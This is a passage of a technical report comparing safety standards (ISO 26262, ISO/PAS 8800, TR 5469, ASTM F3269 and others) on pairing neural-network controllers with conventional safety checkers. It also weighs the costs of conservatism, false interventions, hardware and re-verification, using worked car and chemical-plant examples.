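| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network decides when to brake for an obstacle |
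| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make decisions automatically | A network diagnoses worn brakes |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes part of the braking software |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | An AI tool helps to design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network drives, and so affects how often emergency braking has to act |
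| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network on a separate computer adjusts the air conditioning |

At Level D, existing standards apply regardless of class. At all other levels, Class II technology needs a tailored set of requirements, and TR 5469 identifies no adequate methods for Class III. It allows a component to keep learning in service only at Level D.

### How a surrogate changes the usage level

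A network that decides when to brake for obstacles is at Level A1. If it is also Class III, TR 5469 offers no way to justify using it. If the developers add a conventional checker that can prevent a collision by itself, the checker performs the safety function and the network only drives the car. The network is then no longer at Level A1, but it could be at either Level C or Level D.

The difference is crucial for a Class III network, because Level C is no easier for it than A1. TR 5469's example of Level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. A learned driver does this, since it triggers the checker whenever it gets too close to an obstacle. To reach Level D, the developers need "sufficient segregation and behaviour control", but TR 5469 does not define how much is sufficient.

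The developers' best argument is probably that the surrogate would keep the car safe however often the network triggered it. The car's switching rule supports this, because its proof holds even if the network commands acceleration in every control cycle. The surrogate's hardware would also have to meet its hourly failure target under constant demand. But if the surrogate misses some unsafe outputs, as an interval check does, the network's error rate still affects safety, and Level C is the more accurate classification.

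The same network can have different levels for different hazards. With a lidar checker, it might reach Level D for stationary obstacles but remain at Level A1 for cyclists who swerve into the road. A learned monitor that triggers the fallback controller is itself at Level A1, so it only moves the problem from one network to another. Extracting a decision tree from a network counts as using AI in development, and this use is Level B1 if the tree then controls the machine.

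### The architectures it describes

According to TR 5469, designing a system that stays safe when a component fails is better than relying only on improving the AI. TR 5469 describes three architectures, which developers can use separately or together.

In one arrangement, a non-AI back-up takes over when a monitor detects a problem. The back-up can be another controller or a switch that cuts the power. TR 5469 lists four things for the monitor's developers to consider: which faults it detects, how those faults show up during operation, how well it performs compared with other monitors, and what it does after detecting a fault. The monitor can also use AI if the developers justify its independence from the main component. One suggestion is to train a simpler network on the main network's outputs and use it to predict how far to trust those outputs. The independence of such a monitor would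 be hard to justify, because a network trained this way can copy the original's mistakes.

A supervision function can also keep the AI within limits. TR 5469 warns that limits calculated only from the current input are usually unsuitable for machines that respond slowly to commands, and recommends methods such as barrier functions for those machines. It also suggests using the barrier to trigger a conventional controller, since a barrier can hold a system inside its safe region without moving it back towards the middle.

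The remaining architecture combines the outputs of several learned models, for example by a vote. TR 5469 suggests using different teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors to make the models less likely to fail together. It accepts that developers can use verification and simulation to argue that redundant networks have no common-cause failures.

This last suggestion is the weakest. To show with 95% confidence that two networks fail together on fewer than one demand in 100,000, developers would need about 300,000 independent simulated demands without a joint failure. The simulation would also contain only situations its designers thought of, and any they overlooked are likely to be missing from both networks' training data too. Bloomfield and Rushby's view that nobody can validate a claim of independence seems more realistic.

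### The successor has not been published

ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which, unlike TR 5469, can set requirements. It was still a draft in June 2026, according to *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), a presentation from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

The specification has three parts, which cover requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period for the committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue. A committee draft is an early stage, and later ballots can still change the text.

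The specification's requirements are not yet final, but DIN, the German standards body, lists three uses that the first part will cover: AI within a safety function, AI in the development of safety functions, and a non-AI safety function that keeps an AI system safe. The third is the surrogate arrangement. Developers will have to apply the specification together with existing functional safety standards, so a surrogate would still need its integrity level from a standard such as IEC 61508.

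A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the document, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. In a talk abstract, the safety consultancy exida says the work is taking longer than expected and asks whether the proposed methods suit the task or whether crucial ones have yet to be discovered. This uncertainty mostly affects AI that performs a safety function. A conventional surrogate can already follow IEC 61508.

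European law may give manufacturers another reason to use a surrogate. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery, which applies from January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This category would not include a conventional surrogate. The wording leaves some doubt about whether it includes a network that stops learning before sale.

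### How ISO 26262 splits a requirement

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements for cars by automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (lowest) to D (highest). Requirements with no safety rating are marked QM, for quality management, which means a normal quality process is enough.

Developers can divide one requirement between two redundant elements with lower ratings, a technique called ASIL decomposition. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) gives three reasons for doing so: an element may be too complex to meet a high ASIL, meeting it may cost too much, or the element's developers may not have followed ISO 26262 at all. All three could easily apply to a learned component.

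The permitted splits, which No Magic also lists in the documentation for its engineering software, are as follows:

| Original requirement | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| ASIL C | B + A, or C + QM |
| ASIL B | A + A, or B + QM |
| ASIL A | A + QM |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1, and so on up to D as 4, the two levels in each pair add up to the original level. The numbers are only a memory aid, since the rule does not give a failure rate for the pair.

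Each of the two elements must be able to achieve the safety goal by itself, and they must be sufficiently independent of each other. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that without this independence, both keep the original rating. So if developers tried to lower a learned component's rating from ASIL D but could not show sufficient independence, the component would stay at ASIL D.

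The second edition of these rules, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), is still in force, and a third is in preparation. Its part on decomposition was a working draft in March 2026, so the rules for splitting requirements could still change. The software part had reached the later Draft International Standard stage by June.

### A learned planner and its checker

Suppose a neural network plans a car's path and speed ten times per second, and the car must never hit a stationary obstacle. Hazard analysis rates this requirement ASIL D.

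Splitting the ASIL D requirement into B + B would require the developers to build the planner to ASIL B. With C + A, the planner would still have a rating. The planner can remain unrated only with D + QM, and the checker then has to meet the whole requirement at ASIL D. Engineers write this split as QM(D) for the planner and D(D) for the checker, with the original level in brackets.

The checker's rating extends to everything it depends on:

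- **Finding the obstacle.** The checker needs its own sensor and a conventional detection algorithm, such as the lidar detector. If it took the obstacle's position from the planner's camera network, a lorry that the network missed would be invisible to both. The network would then have to meet ASIL D.
- **Deciding when to act.** At 20 m/s, the checker rejects the plan if the gap is below 63.7 m. The speed measurement and the computer that makes the comparison need ASIL D too.
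- **Stopping the car.** The checker's braking command must reach the brakes even if the planner's computer has crashed. Both elements use the same brakes, so splitting the requirement does nothing to lower the brakes' own rating.

The checker also cannot just switch the planner off. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that ISO 26262 tacitly assumes a vehicle is safe once a faulty function has been switched off. That assumption holds for cruise control with an attentive driver. An automated car travelling at 20 m/s would cover 100 m in five seconds with nothing controlling it, so it needs a fallback controller at ASIL D as well.

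Even then, the planner is unrated only for this requirement. Suppose the car is also required not to brake hard without reason. The collision checker would not enforce this, because a planner that brakes fully on an empty motorway would always pass it. If hazard analysis rated the braking requirement ASIL B, the developers could split it into B + QM by adding a second checker that permits hard braking only when the lidar detects an obstacle.

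The two checkers could then conflict with a third requirement. If the camera network detected a cyclist the lidar missed, the second checker would stop the car from braking hard enough. Under ISO 26262, an element takes the highest rating among the requirements it must meet. If avoiding cyclists is an ASIL D requirement and only the network can meet it, the planning system still contains an ASIL D network, however good the checker for stationary obstacles is.

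### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a software fault or a broken sensor. A network can also cause a crash while every part works as designed, because it misjudges an unusual scene. ISO 21448 covers such shortcomings in systems with complex sensors.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance specific to AI. It covers systematic errors, random hardware errors and what it calls output insufficiencies in AI elements, according to the scope in BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains how developers use it with the other two standards, in a case study of a network that estimates a battery's charge. Developers derive AI safety requirements from the whole system's safety requirements and allocate them to the AI system. If the AI system cannot meet them, developers revise the design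 around it.

Developers can add a surrogate during this process. If tests showed that the planner often misses pale trailers against a bright sky, they could add the lidar checker, reduce the planner's share of the safety requirement and repeat the analysis. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore matters most for hazards that the checker does not cover. It is a publicly available specification, which makes it provisional and voluntary. ISO has registered a project for a full International Standard on general requirements for AI safety in road vehicles.

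### Aviation

ASTM F3269 is the standard that most directly addresses pairings. ASTM International, a body that publishes voluntary industry standards, issued it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and broadened it in 2021 to other aircraft systems. It describes how to surround a complex function, such as a neural network that steers, with trusted monitors and recovery functions. The monitors and recovery functions must meet the assurance level set by the safety assessment, but the complex function does not have to. Cofer's demonstration with a taxiing aircraft used this approach.

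A manufacturer can present compliance with F3269 as evidence, but the aviation authority decides whether to accept it. The authority also has to judge whether the safe boundaries are right and whether the monitors leave enough time for recovery.

Airliner developers usually follow a stricter rule in SAE's ARP4754B, a guideline that grades development from level A (most rigorous) to E. If a catastrophic accident would require two independent parts to go wrong, one part can be at level A and the other no lower than C, or both can be at level B. Unlike D + QM in a car, neither option leaves the second part unrated.

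In its 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also expects developers to provide "learning assurance", which is evidence about the data, the training and the resulting model. Developers then consider whether the remaining risk calls for an extra layer of protection, such as an output monitor with a conventional back-up. A surrogate therefore supplements the evidence about the network and does not replace it. The paper covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

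The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal provisions in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. They include acceptable means of compliance, which are methods that EASA recognises in advance. An applicant can propose a different method but has to justify it.

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are also writing an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for developing aeronautical systems with machine learning. They first published a statement of concerns in 2021. As of June 2026, they planned to publish the standard at the end of the year, according to ELISA.

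### Space and nuclear power

European space projects follow standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which become binding when a customer writes them into a contract. The ECSS machine learning handbook of November 2024 describes the safety cage as one way to contain a learned component. ECSS handbooks are only advisory, so the customer and the developer have to agree on how rigorously to build the cage and how much evidence the component needs.

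In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published joint principles titled *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators advise developers to start from established safety engineering and to consider the consequences of a failure and how much autonomy the AI has. The principles create no new legal duties and do not approve any particular architecture.

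In Britain, a nuclear operator must persuade the Office for Nuclear Regulation that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The office judges the operator's whole safety case, so pairing a learned component with a higher-integrity surrogate does not guarantee acceptance. Sizewell B shows that a complex protection system backed up by a simple one can be acceptable. However, its complex system had its own reliability target and contained no machine learning, so it is not a precedent for leaving a learned component unrated.

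### Where they disagree

The documents disagree most about whether the learned component can remain unrated.

| Document | Can the learned component remain unrated? | What the assessor has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| TR 5469 | Yes, at Level D | How much segregation and control is sufficient |
| ISO 26262 | Yes, if the checker meets the whole requirement | Whether the two are sufficiently independent |
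| ISO/PAS 8800 | Only where it has no safety requirements to meet | Whether the system's design gives it the right requirements |
| ASTM F3269 | Yes | Whether the boundaries and recovery functions are adequate |
| ARP4754B | No, if the failure could be catastrophic | Whether the two are independent |
| EASA concept paper | No, learning assurance still applies | Whether the remaining risk needs another layer |
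| ECSS handbook | No binding rule | What the project needs |
| Nuclear principles | No binding rule | The whole safety case |

An assessor who knows nothing about an unrated component has to assume that it could fail on every demand. This sets p_A to 1 in Littlewood and Rushby's bound, p_A × p_B, which leaves only p_B, the doubt about the surrogate.

The aviation guideline's minimum level for the second part provides some protection if the surrogate is faulty. But this protection depends on the evidence behind the level, which is hard to produce for a neural network. A nominal level C could give an assessor false confidence, and would make each retraining more expensive because developers would have to renew the evidence.

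ISO 26262's approach is reasonable when the surrogate can meet the full requirement by itself, as it can for a car approaching a stationary obstacle at a moderate speed. It is much harder to defend when the surrogate's coverage is incomplete, because accidents then become more frequent as the network gets worse. Developers then need some evidence about the network's error rate, even if the standard lets them label the network QM.

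The documents also differ on when a monitor may use machine learning. TR 5469 permits it if the developers can justify the monitor's independence, whereas F3269 requires the monitor to reach the assurance level set by the safety assessment, whatever technology it uses. F3269's condition is much harder to meet for a monitor that works on camera images.

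## What does the pairing cost, and when is it worth paying?

A pairing can satisfy every standard and still not be worth building. The surrogate makes the system more cautious, sometimes intervenes when nothing is wrong, and needs its own hardware, development and maintenance. The pairing is worth building only if the learned component performs better than the surrogate would alone, and the surrogate leaves it enough freedom to do so.

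### What caution costs

Conservatism is the performance a system gives up because its surrogate assumes worse conditions than usually hold. Suppose a car can see 60 m ahead and takes 0.5 s to start braking. If the surrogate assumes a deceleration of 4 m/s², as in the stopping-distance example, the car may drive at up to 20 m/s (72 km/h). If it assumed 8 m/s², the limit would be 27.2 m/s (98 km/h). A 10 km journey takes 8 minutes 20 seconds at the lower speed and just over 6 minutes at the higher one. The journey takes the extra two minutes even on dry days, when the car could brake hard enough for the higher speed.

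The loss is greater if the surrogate can guarantee detection over only part of its sensor's range. Bansal and colleagues limited a simulated car to 64 km/h, but it could have driven at 139 km/h if detection had been certain over the lidar's whole range.

Engineers can recover some of this performance with a sensor that measures grip, or with enough computing power to calculate reachable states during operation.

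### Needless interventions

Even if a monitor wrongly rejects only one safe output in 10,000, at ten decisions per second (36,000 an hour) it will intervene needlessly 3.6 times an hour. To reduce this to once per 1,000 hours, it could reject only one safe output in 36 million.

Making the monitor wait for three rejections in a row helps less than it might seem, because errors tend to persist from one camera image to the next. The wait also delays justified interventions by 0.2 s, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 m.

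Needless braking is dangerous mainly because the vehicle behind may hit the car. Suppose the driver behind reacts after 1.5 s and then brakes just as hard. The gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by 1.5 s. An emergency stop from 20 m/s therefore shrinks the gap by 30 m, and a driver following 20 m behind would hit the car. If the car slowed by only 5 m/s, the gap would shrink by 7.5 m and the same driver would not hit it.

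Automatic emergency braking supervises a human driver much as a surrogate supervises a network, and it has caused crashes of this kind. *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* (2026) describes a recall of more than 421,000 vehicles that could brake suddenly because Hyundai had "conservatively tuned" the camera software that detects impending crashes. Hyundai found 376 reports from an 18-month period. In four of them, a vehicle following closely hit the Hyundai from behind, allegedly injuring four people in total. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes an earlier investigation of Freightliner and Western Star trucks, for which the American road safety regulator reviewed hundreds of reports of false activations, including 24 of crashes, 13 of alleged injuries and one of a death. Some truck drivers told the regulator that shadows had set off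 their brakes.

Milder interventions have done less harm. The same regulator investigated nearly 695,000 Teslas that slowed down for no apparent reason. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) says that drivers reported losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speeds but never stopping completely. It attributes the slowdowns to the driver-assistance software, not the emergency braking. Over 1.5 s, that loss of speed would shrink the gap to the car behind by 7 to 13 m. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulator judged the risk low and closed the case after software updates. Complaints had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three so far in 2026. Complaints do not give a rate per hour of driving, but the comparison favours surrogates that correct a command gradually over those that can only brake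 fully.

In a factory, a needless shutdown usually costs money rather than injuring people, but a chemical reactor that tripped 3.6 times an hour would probably never finish a batch.

### Hardware and delay

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes Simplex systems built for two real machines and what the trusted side needed. One machine balances a rod on the end of a rotating arm, and the other is a small rover that drives along a corridor. Separate computers would have added size, weight and power consumption, so the team ran the network and the trusted software on one chip. They kept the two apart with a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines.

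The trusted software took one of the chip's four processor cores for the pendulum and two for the rover, which left less computing power for the networks. The rover's lidar, motors, camera and internet connection also had to share a few ports, and each port could belong to only one side, so the team needed several attempts to find a division that worked. The rover's network and monitor used the same lidar distances, which saved the cost of a second lidar but meant that a lidar fault could make both fail.

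More than 99% of messages between the two sides of the rover's computer made the round trip in 10 microseconds or less, a negligible delay in a 100 ms control cycle. The pendulum's control cycle lasts only 4 ms, and its longest measured round trip, including the network's calculation, took 3.98 ms.

This lack of time affected the pendulum's safety argument. Nesti and colleagues omitted the margin for one more control cycle because there was too little time and computing power to predict the next state, and because they considered their estimate of the recoverable set cautious enough. The omission caused no problem in their experiments, but a safety case would need stronger evidence.

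A surrogate that runs in parallel with the network does not have to slow it down. In the simulation by Bansal and colleagues, the safety software took an average of 7.7 ms per cycle, compared with 70 ms for the main perception software. But if a checker has to approve every command before the machine carries it out, its running time adds to the delay. The safety software's longest cycle took 48 ms, and a car moving at 20 m/s would travel about 1 m further during a delay that long.

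Nesti and colleagues give no prices, and they leave the extra power consumption to future work. The trusted side of their rover ran Linux and a general-purpose robotics package that sometimes behaved unexpectedly. A product with an integrity level would have to replace this software or justify using it, which could easily cost more than the extra processor cores.

### Development and re-verification

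According to Winther and Fredriksen, developers who add AI to a machine that already has a safety function have to develop the monitor and document the additional independence. If there is no existing controller to use as the fallback, they also have to build one to the required level. In return, they avoid most of the work of verifying the network each time they retrain it.

Let S be the cost of building and assuring the surrogate, R the cost of rechecking the pair after each retraining, and V the cost of verifying a retrained network directly. If V is greater than R, the pairing becomes cheaper once the number of releases exceeds

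S / (V − R).

If S is ten person-years, R is 0.2 and V is two, the pairing takes less total effort from the sixth release onwards. These figures are invented, but the formula shows that a surrogate suits a network that developers retrain often. If nobody can verify the network with any amount of effort, V is effectively infinite and the choice no longer depends on which option takes less effort.

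R is small only if the argument for the surrogate does not depend on how the trained network behaves, as with the proof of the car's switching rule. If developers must remeasure the surrogate's coverage after each retraining, much of the saving disappears.

A change in operating conditions affects the surrogate even when the network stays the same. If the car starts to tow a trailer and can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs about 77 m to stop from 20 m/s instead of 60 m, so engineers have to recalculate the recoverable set and repeat the tests.

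Small configuration changes matter too. Land Line describes a recall of more than 6,000 Paccar trucks whose radar software could fail to save its settings. The software then reverted to a default that placed the radar further left than it was, so the trucks could brake for objects in the next lane. Paccar estimated that only 0.1% of the trucks had the defect, but it had to recall them all.

### If a simple model can judge the output, why keep the learned one?

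Often, a program that can recognise a safe output can also produce one, but not a good one, so the network is still needed. For example, a car that never moves is safe, and so is one that brakes whenever it detects an obstacle within 100 m, but neither is much use as transport.

*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) mentions a learned controller that regulated the level of a tank in a chemical plant, where engineers could not use a PID controller, the standard industrial type. Keeping the level steady was evidently difficult, but preventing an overflow is much easier because a trip that closes the inlet when the tank is 90% full needs only a level sensor, a valve and one comparison.

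*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much faster checking a plan can be than optimising one, in systems that plan 10 or 20 commands ahead. A conventional optimiser took an average of 12 to 35 ms per decision to find a good plan. A neural network proposed a plan, and a conventional filter simulated and checked it, in a total of 0.32 to 0.46 ms.

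This advantage disappears when judging the output requires the same capability as producing it. For example, a program that could reliably detect whether a network had missed a pedestrian would itself have to find the pedestrian.

The advantage also disappears when the safe envelope leaves the component almost no choice. This is the reason for the Bureau of Indian Standards report's warning about components that mimic their limiters. Suppose a network chooses the car's speed, and the surrogate caps it at 20 m/s wherever the car can see 60 m. If the network would choose 25 m/s on most dry roads, the car drives at 20 m/s on those roads, and one line of code could do the same. The network is useful only where it chooses a speed below the cap, such as near a school.

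Clement and colleagues produced a similar effect with a test unrelated to collisions. Their filter keeps a backup plan made of the rest of the last plan it used plus one command from a simple controller. It accepts the network's new plan only if the plan obeys every safety constraint and its penalty, which combines control effort and distance from the target, is no higher than the backup's. Under this strict test, the system used only 35.7% of the network's plans for a vehicle and 4.4% for a robot arm. Near the target, both penalties approach zero, so the filter rejected plans over tiny differences.

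When the new plan was allowed to cost slightly more than the backup, the system used 98.3% of the vehicle's plans and 97.1% of the arm's. The safety constraints had not changed, so the strict version had ignored nearly all of the arm network's plans without providing any extra protection.

### Performance with and without the surrogate

Clement and colleagues tested four simulated machines. The networks broke a safety constraint in 0.6% to 7.0% of test runs without the filter and in none with it.

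They also ran the backup by itself, which shows whether adding the network helped. The table gives the extra cost compared with the conventional optimiser. In the last two columns, each run started from a safe but deliberately poor plan.

| Machine | Backup alone, good first plan | Pair, good first plan | Backup alone, poor first plan | Pair, poor first plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 1.59% | 0.10% | 11.2% | 0.85% |
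| Chain of masses | 0.05% | 0.02% | 70.6% | 0.88% |
| Vehicle | 0.04% | 0.02% | 18.0% | 0.10% |
| Robot arm | 0.00% | 0.26% | 71.3% | 5.3% |

The network removed more than 90% of the extra cost in every case where the first plan was poor, but when the plan was good it hardly helped, and it made the robot arm perform slightly worse. It was therefore worth using only when the backup had a poor plan to follow. However, the simulated machines behaved exactly as the filter's model predicted, which a real machine would not, and the filter had no integrity level.

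In a smaller comparison in 2022, Bansal and colleagues simulated a car passing an obstacle in the next lane, once with their lidar surrogate and once without it, and injected no faults. The surrogate caused some extra braking, but its brief false detections had little effect on the car's speed. The car started at only 1 m/s, so this single scenario doesn't show how the surrogate would affect a car on a motorway.

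Training can reduce the performance lost to a surrogate. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) considers a controller that learns by trial and error while a safety filter corrects its actions. If the same filter stays in service, the controller can, in the limit of training, perform as well as one whose training took the safety constraints into account. Training cannot recover performance that the filter forbids. For example, a car capped at 20 m/s can learn the best way to drive within that cap, but it cannot make up the time it loses by not going faster.

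Experiments in *FAITH* (2026) support the same conclusion. A controller trained without exposure to the filter's corrections performed its task less well because it had not adapted to them. Training with the corrections, however, tunes the network to one surrogate, so changing the surrogate may require retraining.

Designers can also improve the filter. A conventional filter makes the smallest correction that is sufficient now, even if this leads to a larger one later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds a network that estimates how much correction will be needed later. The original safety condition still limits every command, so the safety proof does not depend on the added network. Across 100 collision-avoidance tests, this method roughly halved the average size of the corrections, though it cannot guarantee an improvement in every case.

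### When another approach is better

The cheapest alternative is to use only the simple model, which developers should do when the learned component adds little, as with the robot arm whose first plan was already good. They can find out by running the fallback controller alone on ordinary tasks before they pay for the monitor, the switch and the safety case. A 1% improvement from the learned component is unlikely to justify a pairing.

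Verifying the learned component directly avoids the pairing's conservatism and false interventions. It suits a small network with a few numerical inputs, a precise requirement and infrequent retraining. Winther and Fredriksen consider formal verification impractical for networks with many parameters. However, the rover's network had only three inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, so tools like those used on the ACAS Xu networks could probably analyse it. The analysis would still require a reliable model of the rover's motion, which was hard to obtain because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor.

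Developers can also build the safety constraint into training. In *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025), a controller trained this way stayed safe in 100% of tests and performed better than learned controllers with a safety filter. But supporting a high integrity level would take either a proof or a very long test.

Narrowing the operating conditions works best when the dangerous conditions are rare or a physical barrier keeps them out. A robot in a heated warehouse will not encounter ice. A speed limiter can cap a shuttle bus at 5 m/s, and at that speed the bus needs less than 6 m to stop, even under the cautious braking assumption. The drawback is that the system cannot operate at some times or in some places.

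Suppose the car can always decelerate at 8 m/s² on dry roads and 4 m/s² on wet roads. The table compares its average speeds over all the hours when someone wants to use it, counting its speed as zero when it isn't allowed to drive.

| Share of hours with wet roads | Dry roads only, at 27.2 m/s | All roads, at 20 m/s | All roads, with a trusted grip sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.5 m/s | 20 m/s | 26.5 m/s |
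| 30% | 19.1 m/s | 20 m/s | 25.1 m/s |
| 50% | 13.6 m/s | 20 m/s | 23.6 m/s |

Restricting the car to dry roads is better than using the cautious surrogate if roads are wet less than about 27% of the time. But the car then needs a reliable way to detect dry roads. If the developers have to buy a trusted grip sensor for this, they might as well use it in the surrogate to adjust the speed limit, so that the car can stay in service when it rains.

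The pairing is worth using when none of these alternatives would work and the surrogate leaves the network real freedom. The chemical tank is a good candidate because a standard controller could not do the job, the trip needs only one measurement, and the network can choose any level below 90% without triggering the trip. For the car with a fixed cap of 20 m/s, the developers should probably buy the grip sensor before spending money on a better network.
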